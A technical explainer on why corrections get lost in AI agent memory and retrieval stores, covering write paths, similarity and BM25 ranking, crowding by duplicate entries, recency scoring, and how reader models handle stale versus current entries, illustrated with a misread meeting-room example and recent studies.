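# Why corrections fail to stick in agent memory and retrieval stores

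## How do AI agents store and look up what they remember?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading messages, calling other software and writing files. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It works from its trained weights and its context, the limited text that the program gives it on each call. If the agent needs on Thursday something a user told it on Monday, the program has to save that information in an external memory store and show it to the model again. Each item in the store is called an entry, and is usually a sentence or short passage with a date and perhaps a few labels.

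Entries can be wrong because people misspeak, models misread documents, or facts change. When someone notices, the agent normally saves a correction, which is a later entry that marks an earlier one as wrong or gives the right value. But a search can still return the old entry and miss the correction. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a user whose count of bird species had risen from 27 to 32. Both numbers were in the store, but when the agent was asked about the count, the search returned the entry with 27 and left out the one with 32.

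### The main kinds of memory store

The simplest store is a log, which keeps messages and actions in the order they happened. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, call this linear storage and say systems typically manage it first in, first out. A log keeps the original mistake along with the correction. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for teams that build agents, gives the example of a user who states a preference and later reverses it. The transcript can keep both versions, and the model has to work out which one now applies.

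A notes file is a text document that the agent or a person edits. A big advantage is that anyone can open it and fix a line by hand. Its weakness, according to AAIF, is that current guidance, old decisions and duplicated facts pile up on the same page. A short file needs no search. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about digital building models, the whole file goes into the model's instructions, while the agent uses a search tool to look things up in the vector and graph memories.

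A vector store saves each entry with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it finds entries by comparing those lists. Most deployed memory systems search this way by default, according to *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026).

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and edges. One node might stand for a meeting and another for a room, with an edge between them for "takes place in". *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) groups graphs with database tables because an agent can query both with explicit commands instead of by resemblance. Some graphs also date their edges, so that when a meeting changes rooms, one edge ends and another starts. This suits corrections in principle, but the system must first match "the budget meeting" and "Monday's money meeting" to the same node. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues,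 2026) tested four memory systems and found that the graph-based one did well on questions that needed a chain of linked facts but badly on questions that needed several separate facts side by side.

### From a message to an entry, and back

For example, an office assistant agent that works for a manager named Dana might misread a calendar invitation on Monday and conclude that the budget meeting is in Room 204. The meeting was in Room 310 all along.

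An agent's write path is the set of steps that determine what it stores, merges, changes or deletes when new information arrives. Yuan and colleagues compared three common designs. The simplest saves raw conversation in chunks of three turns, without calling a language model. In the second, a model condenses each session into one paragraph. In the third, built in the style of the memory product Mem0, a model extracts self-contained facts. The system then looks up similar entries in the store, and the model chooses whether to add the new fact (ADD), update an existing entry (UPDATE), or do nothing because the store already has the information (NOOP). On 1,540 questions about long conversations, with the same search method throughout, raw chunks led to 77.9% correct answers, compared with 72.2% for extracted facts and 70.1% for summaries, because rewriting discards details that later questions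 need.

Suppose Dana's assistant extracts facts to store, and it misreads an invitation and adds "The budget meeting is in Room 204." It sends out the agenda on Tuesday and orders coffee on Wednesday, and it notes each action along with the room. Each note records a new event, so ADD is a reasonable choice each time. Three entries now list Room 204, all because of the same misread invitation. When Dana writes on Thursday, "That was wrong, it's Room 310," the assistant stores the correction in a single entry.

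On Friday a colleague asks, "Which room is the budget meeting in?" The system then runs the read path, the steps that choose which entries to give the model. Usually it scores the entries against the question and returns the k highest, known as the top-k. Yuan and colleagues set k to 5, and Deng and colleagues set it to 10. The language model that answers from those entries, called the reader, receives nothing else from the store.

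### How the search ranks entries

To compare meanings, the system passes every text through a separate model that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues used 1,536 numbers per text. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the direction of a question q agrees with that of an entry e:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

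The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the lengths of the lists, so only their direction counts. A value near 1 means the lists point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts are mostly unrelated.

Suppose each text's embedding has only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the text concerns the budget meeting, and the second measures how strongly it concerns rooms. Suppose also that the colleague's question has the embedding (4, 3), which has length 5. An entry at (1, 1) has length 1.41, so it scores (4×1 + 3×1) / (5 × 1.41), or 0.99.

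The main alternative, BM25, ranks by shared words. A word counts for more when few entries contain it, repeating it adds less and less, and long entries pay a penalty. The usual weight for a word is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of entries and n the number that contain the word. Leaving out small words such as "which" and "the", the question comes down to "room", "budget" and "meeting". All four entries contain "room", so it is worth only 0.11. "Budget" and "meeting" each appear in three entries and are worth 0.36 apiece. If the entries count as equally long, the scores are these:

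| Entry | Embedding | Cosine | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget meeting is in Room 204. | (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sent out the agenda for the budget meeting, Room 204. | (2, 1) | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Ordered coffee for the budget meeting in Room 204. | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Dana says that was wrong, it is Room 310. | (1, 3) | 0.82 | 0.11 |

With k = 3, both methods return the three wrong entries and omit the only right one. Both are working as designed, because neither formula has a term for truth or date, though some systems add an entry's recency, importance or past use to its score. With k = 4, both methods also return the correction, but alongside the three wrong entries and with no indication of what "that" refers to.

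The correction would have matched the question better if it had said "The budget meeting is in Room 310, not Room 204." Even then, it would only have matched about as well as the top entry does, because the question names the meeting and not the room. When a query leaves out the value that changed, the old and new versions of a fact match it about equally well. Luo and colleagues similarly note that outdated knowledge can be factually wrong and still highly relevant in meaning, so it tends to cause failures with no visible sign.

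Cosine search can miss an entry that shares exact words with the question, and BM25 misses one that uses different words for the same thing. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid, which pools the top 2k entries from each method and has a language model rerank them. Averaged over the three write designs, accuracy was 57.1% with BM25, 73.4% with cosine and 77.2% with the hybrid. The pool would contain all four entries in Dana's store, and the reranking model might well spot the correction, but in a store of thousands a vaguely worded correction may never reach the pool.

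### What counts as a correction

People use the word for situations that call for different treatment.

When a correction fixes an error, the old value was never true. The meeting was never in Room 204, so the agent should not use that entry to answer any question about the meeting. Anything the agent based on the entry, such as the agenda it sent out, also needs checking.

An update, such as the bird count, is different because the world has changed. If the building manager had moved the meeting from 204 to 310, the old entry would still correctly answer "Where did we meet last month?", so deleting it would lose information. But leaving it unmarked would make it a stale entry, one that is still in the store after a newer value has replaced it.

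A withdrawal takes back a statement without replacing it. If Dana writes, "Ignore what I said about the room, I'm not sure," the right answer becomes "unknown", and there is no new value for a search to find. None of the ADD, UPDATE and NOOP actions handles this. Mem0 itself can also delete, but Deng and colleagues found that deletions made up only 1.02% of its add, update and delete operations. They saw no deletion errors in any system, probably because current benchmarks rarely test deletion, so this is weak evidence that withdrawals work well.

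When a system updates its memory, it also has to recognise when new information adds to a stored fact rather than correcting it. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the store holds "Dan likes pizza". If Dan now hates pizza, the system should remove that entry. If Dan likes burgers, it should keep both facts, because treating the second as a contradiction would lose a true one.

### Where a correction can fail

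A correction changes an agent's answer only if the agent stores it properly, the search retrieves it, and the model that reads the search results uses it.

Storage can go wrong in several ways. The extracting model may reduce Dana's message to "Room 310" with no meeting attached, or choose NOOP because the store already has plenty about that meeting's room. It may also choose UPDATE but change only one of the three wrong entries. An update can also overwrite an entry about something else. In one Mem0 failure that Deng and colleagues traced, a message about a visit to a car show overwrote the entry for an earlier, separate visit.

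At retrieval, even a fully worded correction can miss the cut if enough older entries match the question equally well.

The reader may then see both rooms and still answer 204. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe a general tendency behind such mistakes, in which the agent implicitly assumes its memory is accurate and does not check it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) divides this stage further by giving the model progressively more help. The model first receives the conversation passage that contains a user's preference. If it now succeeds, the original fault lay in retrieval. If it fails, it is told the preference outright. If it then succeeds, it had not understood the passage; if it still fails, it could not apply the preference.

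Improving a later step can't fix a failure in an earlier one, because the search can find only facts that the agent wrote down, and the reader can use only entries that the search returned.

### How researchers assign a failure to a stage

From outside, all of these failures produce the same reply, "Room 204". Telling them apart means looking inside the system.

Garg and colleagues classify memory failures with a fixed series of checks. For each fact that a question requires, a judging model receives the question, the right answer, the whole store and the retrieved entries. It labels the failure a storage error if the store has no trace of the fact, and a summary error if there is a trace but a critical detail is missing. If the entry is intact but outside the top-k results, the failure is a retrieval error. If the answering model received the entry and still answered wrongly, it is a reasoning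 error. The judge's labels matched human labels in 98.4% of 364 classifications.

These checks can trace an apparent retrieval failure to the storage stage. Dana's correction fell outside the top three, but its entry never named the meeting, so a strict judge would call this a summary error, which belongs to storage. In *MemDoctor*, a study of assistants that handle images as well as text, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) similarly blame the update when a fact is merged into a longer entry that the search no longer finds, because splitting the entry again restores the answer.

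Deng and colleagues instead record every operation in the memory system, with its input and output text, and link these records into a graph. They then look for the earliest decisive fault, which is an operation that went wrong even though everything upstream of it was right, and where a fix would have corrected the answer if all later steps had worked ideally. In Dana's case, that would be Monday's misreading. This reasonably identifies where the wrong answer began, but it does not explain why Thursday's correction failed to stop it. Explaining that requires following the correction itself, as Jiang and colleagues do with each fact that an answer needs. They consider a stage at fault when the fact goes in and does not come out.

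Tracing a memory failure to the operation that caused it is hard even for people. Three annotators labelled each of the 160 failures in the *MemTrace* collection, and disagreement between any two of them ranged from 3% to 46%. The automatic tracer named the right type of error in 54% of cases when it used GPT-5.4, and a cheaper variant found the exact faulty operation in 46%. Automatic counts of how many failures occur at each stage are therefore rough estimates.

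The published counts also differ in ways that matter for corrections. Garg and colleagues found few reasoning errors, but none of their five datasets stores a fact and then contradicts it, so their reader rarely had to choose between an old value and a new one. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 of 467 failures in a system built on a small model, and attributed 34% of those 394 to retrieval, 18% to writing, 10% to updating and 38% to the answer itself. Yuan and colleagues report retrieval failures on 11–46% of questions and failures to use a relevant entry on only 4–8%. These are shares of all questions, so they can't be compared directly with Jiang and colleagues' shares of failures, and the retrieval figure includes cases where the store lacked the necessary detail. With raw chunks in the store, the reader accounted for about a quarter of Yuan and colleagues' errors under cosine search and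 a third under hybrid search, which produced fewer errors overall.

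## Why does a search return the wrong entry instead of its correction?

Even a well-worded correction would have had no real advantage over Dana's old entry, because the colleague's question mentions the meeting but not the room. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) calls such a question value-agnostic.

### Why similarity cannot pick the current version

Suppose an entry's embedding is the sum of a part for the subject (s) and a part for the value (v). If the old and new entries have embeddings of equal length, their order depends only on how each one multiplies with the question's embedding q:

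q · (s + v) = q · s + q · v

The wrong entry and its correction have the same q · s, so their scores differ only in q · v, which measures how closely "204" or "310" resembles a question that contains neither number. That resemblance doesn't depend on which room is right. In BM25, a word that isn't in the question adds nothing to the score, so the value can affect the score only by changing the entry's length.

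Measurements of real embeddings support the same conclusion, although real embeddings are not such simple sums. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared pairs of entries such as "the timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds". Contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.812 to the original entry, and restatements in other words had 0.800. Changing one number is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence. Yadav sells a memory product and tested only 22 contradictions and 32 restatements, so the small difference between the averages means little. But the two groups' scores overlap almost completely, so similarity alone could not distinguish contradictions from restatements.

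Murshed measured how often this misleads a search on real facts. StaleBench draws on TempLAMA, a dataset of Wikidata facts labelled with the years from 2010 to 2020 in which each was true. Murshed kept the 892 facts that had exactly one value in each year and changed at least once, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office. The store receives one sentence for each value, in date order, with the date only in the metadata. In Murshed's example, "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" is followed by "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and the question is which team Sagan plays for now.

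Murshed tuned the search methods on 424 of the facts and tested them on the other 468, which produced 995 entries. When the store kept everything, the first result was an outdated version of the right fact on 53.0% of questions with cosine search and 59.2% with BM25. Fewer than 1% of first results concerned the wrong fact, so both methods almost always found the right subject but returned its current version less than half the time.

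The results also look like guessing when broken down by number of versions. For the 423 facts with two versions, cosine search ranked the current one first 48.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, it did so 28.9% of the time, compared with at most 33% for a random pick.

### How copies crowd out a correction

In StaleBench, the current version still appeared in the top five results on 98.5% of questions under cosine search, because most facts had only one old version that could outrank it. Murshed also merged consecutive years with the same value into one entry, so the store held no repeated copies. The current version is harder to retrieve when an agent has written down the same mistake many times.

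Suppose a store holds n wrong entries and one correction, and all of them match the question equally well. The correction is then equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The reader sees the first k places, so the chance that it sees the correction is

P = k / (n + 1), as long as k is no larger than n + 1.

If a correction matched the query as well as Dana's three wrong entries, a search with k = 3 would return it 75% of the time. With 19 wrong copies and k = 5, the search would return it only 25% of the time. Raising k to 10 brings that to 50%, and only k = 20 guarantees that the search returns it. Even when the correction reaches the top five, the other four entries are wrong.

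Saving the correction more than once helps, but slowly. With n wrong copies and m copies of the correction, the chance that at least one correction is among the k entries returned is 1 − C(n, k) / C(n + m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 19 wrong copies and k = 5, two copies of the correction give a 43% chance and five give a 73% chance.

n counts only the entries that match the question as closely as the correction does, so a large store is not a problem in itself. When Murshed added 6,083 entries about other facts, cosine search put the current version first on 46.2% of questions, down from 46.4%.

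Real entries rarely match a question equally well, but the formula still works if they are worded differently and each has the same chance of matching best. It fails if the wrong copies are identical word for word, because they all get the same score and the correction either beats all of them or loses to all of them. If the two wordings are equally likely to score higher, the correction has a 50% chance of ranking first, however many copies there are. A search also usually returns the same results for the same question, so the 25% is an average over many facts and questions, and asking the same question again will not help.

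Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, observed crowding in real agent runs. A user planning a trip stated five constraints, such as being vegetarian, and later asked the agent to list them. The agent could see only the last four messages, so it had to rely on its memory store. It could not see what it had already saved, and it saved some constraints again in different words, up to four times each. By the end, the stores held 7 to 17 entries, and the agent searched once, retrieving at most eight entries (k = 8).

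Duplicates took up two to five of the eight search results in every run. In 12 of the 20 runs, the results left out at least one stored constraint, and the agent's reply left it out too. When Khan and Lipizzi added a check that silently skipped near-duplicate saves, 18 of 20 new runs listed all five constraints, which is good evidence that the copies caused the omissions. These copies were all true and crowded out other true facts, but copies of a wrong entry can crowd out its correction in the same way.

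Crowding also happens in larger stores. *MemX* (2026) reports tests of a memory system with up to 1,014 records. For some kinds of question, the top five results were all variants of one template unless the system filtered out duplicates.

### How the wording of a correction changes its rank

People usually give a full name once and then shorten it. Corrections come later, so they tend to use the short form and rank lower when the question uses the full name. Murshed tested this by using short forms in later entries, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", while keeping the full name in the first entry and the question. This made the oldest entry the best match for the question. With as many short forms as possible, the share of questions with an outdated first result rose from 53.0% to 86.8% for cosine search and from 59.2% to 92.5% for BM25.

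In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences like this in dense retrievers, which search by comparing embeddings. They made pairs of Wikipedia passages that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages that spelled a name exactly as the question did, to short passages, and to passages with the answer near the beginning.

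The retrievers also favoured passages that repeated the subject's name. Both passages in a pair contained the sentence that answered the question and two other sentences, which named the subject again in only one of the passages. The retrievers scored that passage higher. Unlike crowding, this effect can raise the rank of a single entry. A long note that mentions the budget meeting in every line may outrank a correction that mentions it once, although the note's length counts against it.

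These preferences can outweigh whether a passage contains the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote passages that opened with the subject's name twice, followed by one sentence about the subject that did not answer the question. They compared these with passages that had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. All eight retrievers they tested ranked the passage without the answer higher in at least 92% of pairs. They designed this comparison as an extreme case to show how badly a search can go wrong, so it doesn't measure how often searches fail this way.

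In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting the question before searching would reduce retrievers' preferences for repeated names and short passages. They measured each preference with a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error, where a value further from zero means a more consistent preference. Across six retrievers, the average size was 5.17 for repeated names and 15.57 for short passages, so the preference for repetition was real but weaker. Having a language model rewrite the question cut the repetition figure to 2.37. Two methods that searched with an imaginary answer written by the model barely changed it, at 4.86 and 4.99.

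The improvement from rewriting is less reliable than it looks. Goyal and colleagues found that rewriting worked largely by making the scores vary more, which lowers the t-statistic even if the average preference stays the same. Rewriting also failed when they combined several preferences in one passage.

Neither study tested corrections, and Wikipedia passages are longer than most memory entries. Still, the findings suggest that a correction should be short, name the subject in words likely to appear in a question, and give the new value early. "The budget meeting is in Room 310, not Room 204" does all three. The same sentence at the end of a long meeting summary would probably rank much lower.

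### Scores that favour recently used entries

In plain similarity search, copies of a wrong value help it only because each copy can take a place in the results. Some systems also score entries on recency, importance or past use, and these factors can raise a wrong entry's score.

The best-known formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of characters living in a small town. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that search for entries still use it:

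score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the query. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives the entry when the system saves it. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of hours since the system last retrieved the entry. The system rescales each term so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula allows a different weight for each term, but the simulation set all the weights to 1.

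Two details of this formula can make a wrong entry rank above its correction. The model rates importance only once, so a wrong entry keeps its rating after someone corrects it. The formula also measures recency from an entry's last retrieval, not from when it was written, so every search that returns a wrong entry makes it count as new again.

Suppose the budget meeting is weekly. On Wednesday, the assistant wrote its note about coffee for the meeting in Room 204, and on Thursday it saved Dana's correction. Every morning it searches for the coffee order, and the search returns the coffee note but not the correction. On Friday of the following week, a colleague asks which room the meeting is in.

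| Entry | Hours since writing | Recency from writing | Hours since last retrieval | Recency in *Generative Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee note, Room 204 | 216 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Correction, Room 310 | 192 | 0.38 | 192 | 0.38 |

The correction's recency score is about 0.61 lower than the note's, though it would be slightly higher if recency were measured from the date of writing. Rescaling hardly changes that gap if the store also has entries with recency near 0 and near 1. If both entries are equally important, the correction needs a relevance score about 0.61 higher than the note's to catch up, on a scale where the best and worst matches in the store are 1 apart. Two versions of the same fact will rarely differ by that much. A search that returned both entries would renew the recency of both, but until that happens the correction keeps falling further behind.

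The software library LangChain offers a similar rule. Its guide *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever* gives the score as similarity plus (1 − decay rate)^h, where h is again measured from the last access. With a decay rate of 0.01, the coffee note would get 0.99 for recency and the correction 0.15. This 0.84 gap is far larger than any difference in similarity among Dana's four entries.

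Other systems use past retrievals to decide what to forget. *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each entry a retention value R = e^(−t/S), where t is the time since the system last recalled the entry and S is the entry's strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0, which makes the system less likely to forget the entry.

*Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses the same rule, measures t in days and deletes entries whose retention falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. A wrong entry that the system has recalled four times has a strength of 5 and would last 11.5 days after its last use. A correction that no search has returned has a strength of 1, so the system would delete it after 2.3 days, while the mistake was still stored. This is a calculation rather than an observed failure, because the system's tests did not simulate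 the passing of time.

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) limits the advantage of frequently used entries by using the logarithm of the number of accesses. The first access adds 0.69 to the logarithm and the twenty-first adds only 0.05. An entry that the agent uses constantly still has an advantage, but a smaller one than if every access counted equally.

A search system can also record which entries were relevant to earlier questions. In *The Retriever Should Remember*, Feng, Ding and Fan (2026) use a language model to score some of the candidates for each question. They estimate the other scores from past results, including how well each entry has generally scored. This method raised answer accuracy by up to 6.62% over plain similarity search. But they filled the store before asking any questions and never changed it, so the test does not show what happens when a correction arrives with no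 past scores.

### Scores that depend on past success

*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes a score that counts only successful uses of an entry, rather than every retrieval, and subtracts a penalty if the entry is contradicted or stale. Someone or something then has to judge whether each use was successful. If the assistant sends a colleague to Room 204 and never hears back, it may well record a success even if the room was wrong.

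Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own past work and store the grades. The agents tended to grade their wrong answers too highly. To see how this affects a search, suppose the chance of retrieving an entry is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its stored grade and T controls how strongly grades matter. If T is 0.5 and a store has 90 correct entries graded 1 and 10 wrong ones graded 0, wrong entries make up 1.5% of what the search returns. If the agent instead grades the wrong entries 0.8, their share rises 4.7-fold to 6.9%.

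That effect disappears if the search ignores the grades, as it did in the working agent that Asadolahi and colleagues tested. Inflated grades can then matter only by making the agent trust an entry more after retrieving it. The agent with self-graded memory got 54.0% of database queries right, compared with 52.4% for an agent without memory. Lowering the inflated grades raised accuracy to 56.9%.

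Rewarding entries for past success does not necessarily entrench mistakes. In a simulation in *When to Forget* (2026), entries with high scores were retrieved more often, but their scores fell whenever they led to a failure. After 10,000 rounds, the scores were about as accurate as when retrieval ignored them, and no small group of entries dominated retrieval. However, each entry's usefulness stayed the same throughout, so the simulation did not test how quickly an entry that was right for months and then went out of date would lose its high score.

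*MEMOIR* (2026) also reports mildly encouraging results from a working memory system that lets an agent raise the importance of entries that supported its answers. When the agent made up an answer, it could raise the importance of irrelevant entries. Even so, the share of relevant entries in the top five rose by 1.13 percentage points overall, and by 1.50 points when the system ignored feedback it was less than 80% confident in.

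Feedback from the user is better evidence than the agent's own opinion. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) lowers the weight of an entry when the user rejects an answer based on it. Dana's "That was wrong" would lower the weight of the entry the assistant had just used. Any unused copies of that entry would keep their weight, and the next search could return one of them instead.

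### What dates can repair

The simplest repair uses the date the agent wrote each entry. Murshed tested two ways to do this. Date reranking takes the two entries most similar to the question and puts the newer one first. Recency weighting adds a bonus to every entry's similarity score, and the bonus shrinks as the entry gets older. Unlike in *Generative Agents*, the bonus does not reset when a search returns the entry. The table gives the share of the 468 test questions with each result.

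| Search method | Current version first | Outdated version first | Both versions in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.0% | 59.2% | 99.1% |
| BM25 with date reranking | 93.6% | 5.1% | 99.1% |
| Cosine | 46.4% | 53.0% | 97.4% |
| Cosine with date reranking | 92.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% |
| Cosine with recency weighting | 78.4% | 20.3% | 93.6% |

Both methods greatly improve the first result. Recency weighting probably does less well because it uses the same bonus for every fact. A small bonus leaves some old versions ahead of their corrections, and a large one raises recent entries about other subjects.

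Neither method removes much from the top five results. Murshed uses "contamination" to mean that the results include both a current and an outdated version. Date reranking can't reduce contamination, because swapping the first two results leaves the same five entries. The model reading them still receives the old value. When the entries came without dates, one of the two models Murshed tested as readers answered less accurately after reranking.

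Reranking also works worst on the facts that change most. It put the current version first for 96.7% of facts with two versions, but for only 53.3% of facts with three or more. If the two most similar entries are both outdated, choosing the newer one still gives the wrong answer. In Dana's store, the two entries most similar to the question were Monday's note and Tuesday's agenda, which both list Room 204. Reranking would put Tuesday's agenda first without considering Thursday's correction. Including more candidates would help, but the system would need to be given the number of competing entries.

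These methods also need correct dates. When Murshed shuffled the dates among the entries, cosine search with date reranking fell from 92.5% to 48.4% and recency weighting fell from 78.4% to 45.1%, which left both about as good as plain cosine search.

Even with accurate dates, a search that prefers newer entries can return a mistake if the agent repeats it after the correction. If the assistant tells the colleague on Friday that the meeting is in Room 204 and logs its reply, the newest entry about the room is wrong again. StaleBench does not cover this case, because its newest value is always correct. It also leaves out explicit retractions, such as Dana's "That was wrong", so its results for dates apply more directly to updates than to corrected errors.

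## Why does a model follow the old entry when the correction is beside it?

Suppose Friday's search works, and the assistant's reader receives both "The budget meeting is in Room 204" and "The budget meeting is in Room 310, not Room 204." It may still send the colleague to Room 204, because both entries are just text in its context and it has to work out which one to use.

### One old entry against one new one

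*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this choice with a task called FactConsolidation. The task gives a model a numbered list of statements, some invented, in which a higher number means a newer statement. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the right answer is Thomas Kyd.

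They first varied how much text the search returned. From a list of 455 statements, a BM25 search returned up to 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which held between 4 and 34 statements on average. The results always included the newest statement and were ordered from oldest to newest. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still fell from 45% to 40%, 36% and 32% as the token limit rose. Returning more entries makes a search more likely to include the correction, but here the extra entries made the model less likely to use it.

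Most of the errors came from the 74 questions (out of 100) that had an older, conflicting statement. Accuracy on those fell from 25.7% with the smallest budget to 12.2% with the largest. On the other 26, it fell from 100% to 88.5%. The old statement was already in the results at the smallest budget, so the extra text made an existing conflict harder to resolve.

For each of the 74 questions, Poikarayil and colleagues then built two contexts of four statements. The first held the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the second, they replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete one. They told the models in the prompt that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly from the first context but only 44.6% from the second. Qwen3-14B, a larger, newer model, fell from 100% to 87.8%. Across the two models, the swap turned 50 right answers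 into wrong ones, and all 50 wrong answers gave the obsolete value. This is strong evidence that the old statement caused the errors, because the swap was the only change.

It is less clear why the models favored the old statement so strongly. In this task, the old value often matches world knowledge and the new value contradicts it. For example, Beaumarchais really did write *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may therefore have relied on what they learned in training rather than on the older entry as such. The example of Dana's two rooms would not create this conflict, because a model would not have learned either room in training.

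Stronger models do much better on the same task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the whole list, up to 18,332 statements. On questions that needed a single fact, they scored 90% and 92%, while a short program that kept the newest value of each fact scored 94%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 60% on questions that needed a chain of facts, partly because of errors in the benchmark's answer key. For 60 of those 400 questions, the newest statements do not lead to the expected answer. One list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, but the key for one question still expects New Delhi, so a model that followed the rule and used the newer statement would be marked wrong.

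### The order of the entries

Stale entries are also associated with wrong answers in functioning memory systems. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports a pass rate of 6.0% when the retrieved entries included harmful stale ones and 75.8% when they didn't. But questions that lead to stale entries being retrieved may also be harder for other reasons.

Murshed avoided this problem by comparing two variants of one memory system on StaleBench's real facts. Both looked up the subject by name and put the newest version of the fact first, so they returned the same first result on all 468 test questions. One variant kept every older version, which filled the next places in the top five. The other had overwritten the older versions, so entries about other subjects filled those places.

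The entries had no dates. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly from the store where corrections overwrote old entries, but only 32.7% from the store that kept both. GLM-4.6, a larger model, scored 97.9% and 68.4%. The two stores would score the same on a measure based only on the first search result.

Murshed then built small contexts to test how much the order of the entries affected accuracy. The table shows the share of correct answers.

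| Entries in the context | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Current version, then an outdated one | 31.4% | 59.2% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Outdated version, then the current one | 85.0% | 63.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Outdated version only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Without dates on the entries, Qwen2.5-14B largely gave whichever value came last. The order made little difference for GLM-4.6 (a 4.5-point gap, which could be chance), but a single outdated entry lowered its score by at least 35 points in either order. With no entries, the models scored 8.8% and 24.4%, so their answers mostly did not come from training.

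This explains why reranking by date can lower accuracy. Prompts usually list the best match first and put the question at the end, so moving the current version to the top leaves outdated versions closest to the question. With Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, accuracy fell from 55.8% under plain cosine search to 32.9% after reranking. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five entries, putting the best match last, accuracy after reranking rose to 70.3%.

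Reversing the list changed 213 of the 468 answers for plain cosine search, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so the total barely changed. The reversal changed no answers for the stores that overwrote old versions, because the reader had only one version of each fact.

Repeating an old value can also lead a model to use it again. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes*, using conversations in which a user's preferences changed. Each conversation repeated an earlier preference and said plainly that it was no longer current. When they moved that reminder closer to the question, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave an old preference rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave an old preference with the reminder in either position. A correction such as "Room 310, not Room 204" also repeats the old value, so it may carry some of the same risk with a small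 model, though Guo and colleagues did not test that wording.

### Showing dates to the reader

The simplest remedy at this stage is to print each entry's date in the prompt. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) gives an example in which every line begins with the date of the original message and its recipient, and an optional instruction tells the model to use the most recent line if two disagree.

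In Murshed's tests, adding dates to the entries removed almost all of the damage. When each entry showed its year, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly from the store that kept everything, the same as from the overwritten store. GLM-4.6 rose from 68.4% to 95.7%. Adding dates needs no extra call to a model and deletes nothing. The only sign of a drawback was that Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with dates when the context held only the current version.

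The store has to supply the date each fact became true, but Murshed found that neither of the two Mem0 releases in the tests returned that date. Mem0 records when it created or updated an entry, which can be a different day.

Labeling each item with its source and time helps very small models less. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received a stale item and a current one, first without labels and then with them. The labels raised accuracy from 37% to 90% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41% to 95% for the 8-billion one, but the two smaller models reached only 79% and 72%. With the stale item removed, all four scored at least 95%.

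Poikarayil and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion. They numbered the statements and explained the numbering in the prompt, yet Qwen2.5-7B still gave the obsolete value more than half the time. The model's real-world knowledge may account for some of those errors.

### When the wrong entry has the newer date

Dates help only if the newest entry is correct. If the assistant logs its own wrong reply on Friday, after Dana's correction, a model that goes by dates will follow the wrong reply.

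Hu and Ramachandran tested this by writing 150 scenarios in which the prompt contained the right answer as a dated entry from an authoritative source. In one, a calendar lists a meeting in Room B, but a stored note has it in Room A. The model had to pick one of three actions, and the main measure was how often it acted on the stale note.

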